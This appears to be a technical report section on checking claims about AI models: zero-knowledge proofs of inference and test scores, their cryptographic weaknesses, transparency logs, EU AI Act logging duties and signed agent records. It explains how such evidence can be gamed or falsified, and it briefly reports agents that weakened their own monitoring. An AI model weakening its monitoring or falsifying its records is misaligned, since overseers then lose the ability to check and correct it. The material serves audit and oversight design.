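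The circuit is the model rewritten as a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Weights are usually fractions, so programmers multiply each one by a constant and round it. With a constant of 65,536, a weight of 0.731 becomes 47,907. After multiplying two such numbers, the circuit has to divide by the constant to return to the original scale. Division is awkward in a circuit, so the prover supplies the answer and the circuit checks it. To divide 17 by 5, the prover supplies 3 with remainder 2, and the circuit checks that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17. It must also check that the remainder is below 5, because 2 with remainder 7 satisfies the same equation. A circuit for a language model needs a vast number of these checks, and it can accept wrong results if even one is missing.

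Soundness rules out proofs of false statements of this form, but it does not cover how anyone chose $c$, $C$ or $x$.

### From questions to a hash

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions that a prover with a false result would almost certainly fail. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the prover says that $AB = D$ for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers $v$ and check that

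$$A(Bv) = Dv$$

which takes about 50 million. Circuits use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime $p$, and if $D$ is wrong anywhere, the check passes with a probability of at most $1/p$. Zero-knowledge systems apply checks of this general kind to committed values, so that the verifier never sees the matrices.

The prover has to fix $D$ before it learns $v$, or it could pick a wrong $D$ that passes the check for that $v$.

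An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, since an outsider can't know whether the two sides arranged them beforehand. A regulator would probably prefer a file that anyone can check later. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to produce one, in which the prover computes each question with a hash function:

$$v = H(C, c, x, y, m)$$

where $m$ is everything the prover has committed to so far. Any change to $m$ changes $v$ unpredictably, so the prover cannot fit its answers to the question, and anyone can repeat the hash to check that the prover followed the rule.

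The prover can now also make as many attempts as it likes in private. A one-in-a-million chance of cheating might be tolerable when a verifier watches every attempt, but a computer can make a million private attempts quickly. Designers therefore often aim for 128 bits of security, which means a forger would need around $2^{128}$ attempts.

### Inference, training and test scores

One of the best-known systems for language models is zkLLM, from 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives its performance on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a small model by current standards, and compares it with a new protocol that checks only a random path through the network:

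| | zkLLM | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 388.3 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Time to verify | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Computation checked | All of it | A random path |
| Weights revealed | None | Those on the path |

The sampling protocol is tens of thousands of times faster, but it is not zero-knowledge, and one check can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

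If one zkLLM proof covers one answer, proving the results of a safety test with 2,000 requests would take nine days on one machine, or about two hours on a hundred, and a regulator could wait that long. A service that answers a million requests a day would need about 4,500 machines just to generate proofs. Leading models are much larger, which would increase both the time and the number of machines needed, but proofs about a test are clearly closer to practical use than proofs about every answer.

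*DiFR* (2025), which proposes a check that needs less computation, gives less favorable figures. It cites a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues that takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token on the same Llama model. For zkLLM on the 13-billion-parameter version, it lists 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 for the proof. It also repeats an estimate that multiplies these times by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days for the commitment and 18 days for the proof.

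That estimate probably overstates zkLLM's overhead. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that a developer needs to commit to its released weights only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Once an answer exists, the developer can also run the whole text through the model in a single pass, so it may not need a separate proof for each token.

Another way to save time is to prove the parts of a model separately. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer its own proof, with hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. With enough machines, the total time is

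$$T = T_{\text{run}} + \max_{\ell} T_{\text{prove}}(\ell)$$

so the user waits for the slowest layer instead of the sum of all of them. The proofs are small, about 6.9 kB per layer for models up to 768 numbers wide, though the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 is 4,096 wide. The total amount of computing does not fall. The protocol listed in the main text is also only schematic, and the formal proof of its security covers a version in an appendix that links the layers with commitments.

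Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it estimates them by adding up separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial data, not by timing complete runs. The estimates may be too low, because the same setup sometimes ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared the hardware.

The measurements also use a single sequence of 512 tokens. Donaghy and colleagues trained their public model on 400 billion tokens, or about 780 million sequences of that length. Even at one second per sequence, proving the whole run would take a single machine 25 years. For now, re-running randomly chosen steps is the more realistic way to check training.

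The idea of proving test scores goes back at least to South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. (A SNARK is a short non-interactive proof.) They combined proofs of single outputs into evidence that a model with fixed, secret weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. A common fairness measure compares how often a model decides in favour of two groups, $a$ and $b$:

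$$\big|\Pr(\text{approved} \mid a) - \Pr(\text{approved} \mid b)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The circuit runs the model on every case in the dataset, counts the approvals in each group and checks that the difference is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Sound proofs of weak statements

A proof of a test score covers only the cases in the dataset. If a bank proves that its model treats two groups alike on 1,000 sample applications, the model may still treat them differently among real applicants. Anyone can inspect public inputs like those that South and colleagues used, but the proof does not show how the developer chose them. If a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, its developer could publish 1,000 of those 8,000 as the test set and prove a perfect score.

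The regulator can prevent this by choosing the questions after the lab has published $c$. The lab then can't pick easy questions or train that version of the model on the ones the regulator chose. But the lab has to run the computation itself, so it sees the questions, which it never did in the Cambridge audits with protected hardware. The regulator would therefore need new questions for the next model.

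A second weakness is that the circuit may only approximate the model that the public uses. Rounding changes each number slightly, so when two candidate words have almost the same score, the circuit may pick a different word from the served model. The rest of the answer may then differ too. A regulator could ask for both versions' answers to the same prompts, but comparing them would be ordinary testing, which the proof does not cover.

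The circuit can take the random numbers behind a model's choice of words as an input. If the prover supplies these numbers, it can try many sets and prove only the run with the best score. The proof would still be sound, because the model did produce those answers. The regulator could instead supply the random numbers along with the questions, which would add almost no work.

The commitment may also be to a model that nobody uses. In *NanoZK*, the verifier compares $c$ with the "announced model identity", which the company under inspection would normally announce itself. A proof with each answer would tie that answer to $c$, but this is the computationally heavy case from the calculation above. Regulators could instead demand proofs for a random sample of past answers. The lab would have to record every answer when it is given, because otherwise it could run the approved model afterwards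 and submit that result in place of the original answer.

### The 2025 result on Fiat–Shamir

Everything so far assumes that soundness holds. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the Fiat–Shamir method can break soundness in a standard proof system, whereas earlier examples had involved protocols that researchers designed to fail. For any hash function, they constructed a circuit for which they could produce an accepted proof of a false result.

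The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a source of random answers that no program can reproduce. A real hash function is a program, so the argument doesn't cover circuits that can compute it. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a blog post that explains the result, warns that idealised models of this kind can make people confident in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world".

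Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but predicts no practical attacks, because the circuits involved are "still highly contrived" and researchers have known of odd cases since 1986.

That seems right when a neutral party writes the circuit. It is less reassuring for AI oversight, where the developer under inspection may write the circuit. Khovratovich and his colleagues also showed that any circuit has a counterpart that computes the same function but allows false proofs, so a regulator can't tell whether a circuit is safe by testing what it computes. One fix is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. The regulator could also write the circuit or have someone independent write it. An interactive proof avoids the problem because a real verifier picks the questions, but it leaves the regulator with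 no file to show anyone else.

### Faults in the code

Ordinary programming errors have done more damage so far. In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software and found most of them in the circuits, typically because a circuit left out a necessary check. Several systems have also used a Fiat–Shamir hash that does not cover the whole statement, which leaves the proof improperly bound to the statement even though the mathematical design is correct.

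Rekt's *Default Settings* describes what it calls the first confirmed live exploits of deployed zero-knowledge cryptography. Veil Cash and FoomCash, two payment services, had each skipped a step when setting up its proof system and left a placeholder value in use. Veil Cash lost 2.9 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and FoomCash lost $2.26 million a few days later.

Instead of writing circuits by hand, many developers now write an ordinary program and run it in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which proves that the program ran correctly and produced a certain result. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found a critical fault in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The proving system itself was sound, but the library did not fully check a value that the prover supplied, so programs that used the library could accept false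 statements. People on their team confirmed the finding, and OpenVM's developers fixed the fault in version 1.6.0.

A clear example of the difference between a proof and a claim comes from quantum computing. In spring 2026, Google researchers announced a more efficient quantum method for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. To keep the method secret, they used a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) to run a program that tested their design on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources the design needed. The proof showed that the program had accepted some design within the stated limits.

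Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof for a design that looked even better, and Google's verification code accepted it. According to the proof, the design used no Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive quantum operation, when it really used almost six million. Errors in Google's program had made it possible to get a count that was too low, and the proof correctly showed that the program had printed that count. Google has since fixed the program.

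Google's claim seems to have been true, even though its proof was forgeable. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, writes that André Schrottenloher, at the French research institute Inria, published designs with similar resource requirements about two months after Google's announcement. But someone who looked only at the two proofs would have preferred the false claim. A lab that runs a scoring program in a zkVM could have the same problem. If the program miscounts harmful answers, the proof will certify the wrong total.

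Formal verification of circuits is the designers' best response. A computer-checked proof can show that a circuit's equations allow only the correct result, which would expose a missing remainder check. SRI, a research institute in California, has announced zero-knowledge software that it describes as both fast and high-assurance. But as with WPA2, the guarantee covers only the parts and properties included in the verification. In Google's case, an analyst who verified only the proving system would have found no errors, because they were in the program that ran on it.

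### A conjecture that set the parameters

Designers also have to decide how many random checks a proof needs. Systems built from hash functions first turn the record of a computation into a polynomial with $k$ coefficients, then commit to its values at $n$ points. The list of values is called a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than $k$ points, so an error in the record affects most of the list, and the verifier needs to look at only a few positions. If a false list differs from every valid one in a share $\delta$ of its positions, the chance that $q$ random checks all miss is

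$$(1-\delta)^q$$

To save work, the verifier checks a random combination of several lists instead of each one. This is safe only if bad lists rarely combine into one that looks good. Designers therefore need the property, described in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025), that if enough combinations $f + z \cdot g$ are close to valid, then $f$ and $g$ must each be close to valid too.

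Mathematicians had long proved this for $\delta$ up to about $1-\sqrt{k/n}$, known as the Johnson bound. Designers conjectured that it held almost up to $1-k/n$, which allows shorter proofs. With $k/n = 1/4$, each check misses an error with probability 1/4 under the conjecture and 1/2 under the proved bound, so 128 bits of security requires 64 checks instead of 128.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved several versions of the proximity gaps conjecture, including ones behind the widely used FRI family of proof systems. According to *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025), developers had used the conjecture to set the parameters of real systems, and many commentators quickly called the result a huge blow.

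The disproof does not by itself let anyone forge a proof. In the example above, a system with 64 checks still gets about 64 bits of security from them under the proved bound, and its real security is probably much closer to 128 bits. Crites and Stewart suggested modified conjectures to replace the false ones, and the podcast Zero Knowledge describes the loss of conjectural security as slight.

Designers can make more checks and accept a larger proof. Some also want to stop relying on conjectures. The podcast discusses a $1 million prize for progress on the question, as well as plans to move large systems such as Ethereum to provable security. Designers could also use a different error-correcting code. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves the property for a related family of codes, up to the limit designers had hoped for. A regulator who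 reads "128-bit security" on a proof system's data sheet should ask whether the figure is proved or conjectured.

### Proofs that depend on elliptic curves

The more urgent problem at the end of 2026 is with proof systems that use pairings, a mathematical operation on elliptic curves. The most common is Groth16, which produces very small proofs and is used "from Zcash to Risc0" (a digital currency and a zkVM project), according to *Proof Size of Pairing-based SNARKs*. Groth16 is sound only if nobody can compute discrete logarithms on the curve, which means working out how many times a known point was added to itself to reach another point.

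In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from the US government's early December warning that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The advisory lists pairing-based cryptography among the methods operators should look for in their systems, and Valsorda notes that most of it uses curves of about that size. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) agrees about P-256, the most common curve, but adds that no public paper explains the weakness and that nobody outside the government knows whether it extends to pairings.

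Two days after that post, the Ethereum Foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who sent a payment, to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers the cryptography behind such privacy services vulnerable to today's computers, but the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. Tornado Cash uses Groth16, so the warning very likely also applies to pairing-based proofs about AI models.

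The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 may be part of the explanation. The hypothesis held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Proof systems do not normally assume it directly, but a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on curves over a $b$-bit prime field in an expected time of

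$$2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$$

The best earlier general methods needed exponential time, or about $2^{128}$ operations for P-256. The $O$ leaves a constant unspecified, so the formula does not show how long an attack on any actual curve would take.

Hash-based systems are the natural replacement because they don't use elliptic curves, though their proofs are larger. A pairing-based proof that regulators already hold is still good evidence if a reliable timestamp shows that the lab made it before anyone could attack the curve. But if the commitment also uses the curve, a lab that can compute discrete logarithms could make a second set of weights fit a commitment it published years ago. The lab would therefore have to commit to its model again with a method that is still secure.

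## Tamper-evident logs and record-keeping duties

A lab that renews its commitment to a model, or relies on the date of an old proof, needs a record that nobody can backdate without being detected. A transparency log can provide one. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to check certificates, so people have some experience of how they fail.

### A tree of hashes

In a simple hash chain, anyone who wants to check that entry 50 belongs to the list has to work through every later entry. A transparency log arranges its hashes in a tree instead. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. With eight entries, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_8$, the left half of the tree and the root are

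$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{12} &= H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4) \\
h_{1234} &= H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}) \\
\text{root} &= H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})
\end{aligned}
$$

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Engineers often call this signed root a checkpoint.

To prove that entry 3 is in the list, the operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The user hashes entry 3, combines the hash with these three values in order and checks that the result matches the signed root. A proof for a list of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes, which is 3 for eight entries and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is less than a kilobyte.

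A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the list still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with the root $h_{1234}$, and has eight today. The operator sends $h_{5678}$, and a user who kept yesterday's root hashes the two together and compares the result with today's root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, they would not match. The number of hashes in the proof again grows only with $\log_2 n$.

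To fake a proof that an entry is in the list, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. In 2016, Benjamin Dowling, Felix Günther and colleagues used this kind of argument to formally analyze Certificate Transparency, the system of logs for web certificates. They proved four properties, which protect users against a dishonest operator and an honest operator against false accusations. The proofs assume that nobody can find such a pair of inputs and, for some of the properties, that nobody can forge signatures. The four properties don't cover whether the entries are true or whether anybody reads them.

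### Two lists and independent witnesses

An operator can also keep two lists and show one to a regulator and the other to the public, each with valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Neither side would notice until they compared roots.

Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting versions. Users then accept a root only if at least $k$ of $n$ known witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of $k$ witnesses share at least $2k-n$ members, so an operator who wants to maintain two lists needs at least

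$$2k-n$$

dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough. Raising the threshold to four means the operator needs three, but the log then stops working for users if two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses compare hashes and don't need to read the entries. They can establish that everyone sees the same list, but this doesn't show that the entries are true.

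### The precedent of web certificates

Certificate Transparency was developed in response to a 2011 attack in which someone hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Browsers accept a certificate from any authority they trust, so a false certificate could harm a website's owner who had never dealt with the authority that signed it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Certificate Transparency's logs are meant to let people detect false certificates after they are issued, not to prevent them from being issued.

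Several organisations run the logs, including the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs. Each timestamp is a log operator's promise to add the certificate, not an inclusion proof, so somebody still has to check that the certificate was added. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that name their sites.

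Cloudflare also runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Devices that reach it over an encrypted connection check a certificate for that address. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list in September 2025, reported that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued several certificates for 1.1.1.1, three of which were still valid.

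Cloudflare counted twelve certificates, none of which it had authorised. Fina issued the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. The first public report Cloudflare lists is from 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's list gives issue dates rather than logging dates, but authorities normally log a certificate at about the time they issue it, so the oldest entry had probably been public for just over 18 months by then. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the reports, two of them within about a minute, and these revocations apparently attracted no attention either.

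Cloudflare sells a service that warns customers about this kind of certificate, but it wrote of its own monitoring, "We failed three times". Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address. Cloudflare handles too many certificates for staff to review by hand, and its filters were too weak for that volume. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two private reports before a post on the public mailing list reached the right team.

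The evidence had been available all along, and finding it took little effort once people looked. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates 15 minutes after declaring an incident. By the next day, other members of the mailing list had searched Fina's records and found more certificates that looked improper, including one for an address belonging to Oracle.

Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. The major browsers outside Microsoft's ecosystem did not trust Fina by default, which limited the danger.

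The case also shows how a certificate can stay out of the logs. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not. Fina could have issued working certificates for those programs without logging them, and an attacker would have had good reason to do so. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

### Logs of approved software

Some private AI services publish the measurements of their software in a transparency log. When Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it said it would log the measurement of every production release. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose hardware reports contain a logged measurement. Apple therefore cannot send one customer's requests to a special build unless it publishes that build's measurement, because the phone would otherwise refuse the server.

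The log also makes it harder for a company to quietly change its reference values or give different people different versions, because everyone can see the values and their history, provided they all see the same log.

Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or once an update was available, whichever came first. Until then, outsiders might know that a release existed but be unable to examine it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. It still sees a benefit, because an operator can no longer quietly deploy a malicious build and hide it later. That benefit is largest when the operator cares about its reputation and some researchers are likely to look.

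### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, but they need not be transparency logs. High-risk systems include those with certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and those that are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
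| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help providers and deployers monitor it. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the result.

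*Article 19* (activeMind.legal's copy) and *Article 26* (the European Commission's copy) set the six-month minimum. Both require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the minimum. Six months may be too short for problems that nobody is looking for. Half of the twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 were more than six months old when the public learned of them.

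None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. They don't mention signatures, hashes or copies held by an outsider, and an ordinary file that an administrator can edit could satisfy their wording.

The record-keeping duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit duties such as those in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

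Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises one of them, ISO/IEC 24970, as it stood in December 2025. Systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with error codes, recovery attempts, timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft also covers secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and an outside recipient would have to guarantee the logs' integrity. These are ordinary access controls, which help against an intruder or a careless employee but offer little protection if the company itself wants to change the record. VDE mentions no hash trees or witnesses, and says the draft prescribes no fixed format.

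The second draft, EN 18229-1, is the European standard intended to support the Act directly. CEN sent it to its national members for comment in May (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted a month later that neither standard was final. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reported that by late September ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and EN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, which would leave companies about six months before the earliest duties begin.

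### Signed records of what agents did

Some researchers and companies already go further than the Act in recording what AI agents do. Sokolov proposes a signed record of each action, including who authorised it, the inputs, the agent's use of tools and the outcome. Hashes link the records to each other. He compares these records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and wants to add a hardware report, which would be closer to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

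A reviewer would get two verdicts for each action. The first is whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or impossible to classify. The second is whether the machine's report matched the approved configuration, contradicted it or was out of date. Sokolov is most interested in actions that look authorised in the agent's record but where the hardware report contradicts what the operator claimed to be running.

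He ran the test on an emulated security chip and used a synthetic record of an authorised action throughout, so the test covered only three of the nine possible combinations.

Other designs differ mainly in who signs. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs records of an agent's run and can prove, with about $\log_2 n$ hashes, that entries have only been added to its log. It also addresses how to record that someone removed a password or other secret without revealing the secret. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives the agent's request sign the receipt, so if an agent orders a bank transfer, the bank signs. This seems better for oversight, because the bank knows what it received and normally has no reason to protect the agent's operator.

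An IETF draft on agents' identities requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao points out that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested and omit details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could therefore prove that an agent asked to send an email, but not to whom.

### False entries

The program that runs an AI agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to one harness and then made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the chain verified in all 28 runs.

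The chain worked correctly, but the program decided what to write before it computed the hash, so the hash protected the false version. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 had no such log.

Tamper evidence is still worth having because it limits when a company can falsify its records without being detected. With an ordinary file, the company can delete damaging entries after an accident. If outsiders hold regular checkpoints of the log, the company has to falsify entries before the next checkpoint, often without knowing which ones will matter. Without these checkpoints, whoever holds the signing key can rebuild the whole chain and sign it again.

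### Missing entries

Logs can omit events without anyone intending to hide them. SWE-agent, a widely used research program for coding agents, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs with one model had gaps of this or a closely related kind, though they contained nothing false and appeared complete.

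Zhao proves that no check of the log alone can rule out unrecorded actions. Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with approval, and logs them. In a second scenario, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both scenarios, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result. If that result is "every email had approval", it is wrong in the second scenario. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same two entries in both. Disproving the claim is easier, since one genuine entry for an unapproved email is enough if the list of approvals is complete.

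Comparing an agent's log with a record kept by someone else can reveal omissions. In Zhao's example, every external email has to pass through a mail gateway with its own log. If the gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, the agent's log may have omitted one, or a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. The proof assumes that the gateway's log is accurate and that neither the agent nor its team controls it. In the example, another department of the same firm runs the gateway. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a regulator who suspects the firm would want the recipients' records too. Receipts from AI chips have a similar weakness if the party under inspection owns the chips.

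Agents can also affect what other systems record about them. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Dai and colleagues tested the remedy by keeping a separate ledger of what passed between the program and the model. They compared it with the program's own record in both directions, which exposes additions as well as omissions. They also asked AI models and people to spot altered records without the ledger:

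| Who or what checked | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority vote of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Automatic comparison with the ledger | 97% | 0% |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, with 66 altered and 84 unaltered records, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Gemini scored high mostly because it tended to label any record as altered. The researchers controlled the ledger themselves, so the test does not show what would happen if the company under inspection controlled both the records and the ledger.

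### Unread entries

The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were genuine entries in working logs, but nobody publicly objected to them for about 18 months. Similarly, the Trusted Computing Group says hardware reports have no effect on security if a verifier stores them where nobody checks.

More careful reading would help only up to a point. The readers in the table could see every record and still missed many of the alterations. Having software routinely compare records is more promising, but someone has to decide what it should check for. Cloudflare had such software, but it was not set up to alert on the one kind of certificate that mattered.

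Website owners have a reason to read certificate logs, since a false certificate can harm them directly, and searching for their own domain names shows them most of what they need. A log of an AI company's safety tests or its agents' actions has no such obvious reader. People harmed by an agent may not know that it was involved, and privacy rules will often prevent them from seeing the log. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their high-risk systems but does not specify how much of the log anyone has to read.

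## How to audit a claim made for an attestation

A log is of little use unless someone reads it and decides how much it supports. The steps below, taken in order, should suit a regulator or journalist who has the signed data and the published documents but no access to the machines.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false. Nobody can check "our AI is verifiable", but "the agent sent no customer data to an unapproved tool in March" names an agent, an act and a period.
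2. Write down what the signed data literally state, before thinking about what they mean. Otherwise it is easy to read the conclusion into the data, as the 1989 analysts of Needham–Schroeder did.
3. List every premise that has to hold for the claim to follow from the data. To find them, imagine that all the signatures are valid and the claim is still false, and ask how that could have happened.
4. Note who vouches for each premise and what they gain if people believe it. For some premises it will be only the company under inspection, or nobody.
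5. Read what the threat model excludes. An exclusion that is harmless to one reader may cover the very party that another reader suspects.
6. Check freshness, coverage and revocation. A valid report can be out of date, describe a tenth of the activity, or come from firmware that its maker no longer approves.
7. Ask what result would have shown the claim to be false, and whether anyone outside the company has tried to get it. If every possible result would have fitted the claim, the evidence does not support it.

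The list of premises usually lowers confidence more than people expect, because all of them have to hold at once. If premise $i$ holds with probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{all hold}) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)$$

If a claim rests on eight premises, each 95 per cent certain, the probability that all eight hold could be as low as 60 per cent. If the premises are independent, it is 66 per cent. A claim with a failed premise may still be true, but it is unsupported. An auditor should therefore start with the least certain premise, which is rarely the validity of the signature.

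### TRACE: the announcement and the record

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for signed records about AI agents. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE's governance.

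In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that wide adoption of TRACE would let people set limits on AI agents and "prove what they actually did". A testable version of this claim is "the record for this session shows everything the agent did, and the company's rules applied throughout".

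*TRACE*, the project's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, contains a sample record. The table gives its most important fields. The last column is partly inference, because the sample does not show who filled in each field.

| Field | What the sample states | What a reader has to assume | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a digest of its weights | This model produced the agent's answers | Anthropic, if the digest came from there |
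| Runtime | An AMD SEV-SNP chip and a measurement | The chip is intact and the software sound | AMD and the software's developer |
| Policy | The digest of a set of rules, and the mode "enforce" | The rules forbid the right things | The operator |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Someone labelled the data correctly | The operator |
| Tool calls | A digest and the number 3 | The agent made no calls by another route | The operator |
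| Appraisal | "Affirming", and a verifier's address | The verifier applied a suitable standard | The verifier's owner |

Three of the six rows lead back to the operator, the party a regulator would be checking. A reader can verify that nobody has changed the word "confidential" since the signing, but not that the label was right, although the project describes each field on its page as "independently verifiable". The data label is still a promise after it is signed, so it does not fit the slogan in OPAQUE's slides, "Deliver math to your auditor. Not promises."

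A company that calls Claude over the internet cannot compute the weight digest in the first row, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. It could copy a digest that Anthropic supplied, but the record would still not show which model Anthropic's servers used in that session. The attested guardrail that relied on an outside classifier had the same gap.

### What the makers concede

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), by OPAQUE's own chief platform officer, gives the frankest account of the limits. It appeared a month before the announcement and describes cMCP, the program that serves as TRACE's reference implementation. Agents use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, to send requests to tools such as databases and email. cMCP is a gateway between the agent and the tools, and it can run in a TEE. It checks each request against the company's rules, then allows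 it, blocks it or blanks out part of it. It adds every decision to a hash-linked log and signs a record at the end of the session.

Siddique writes that the attestation does not prove that the rules are the right ones. It also assumes that an attacker does not have physical possession of the machine, and he cites the TEE.fail attack as the reason this matters. The record covers much less than Fulkerson's phrase implies. It covers only the gateway, so it shows which tools the agent called, the result of applying the rules to each call, and which rules the gateway had loaded. If an agent orders a payment, the record can show that the gateway passed the request on, but not what the bank's software did with it.

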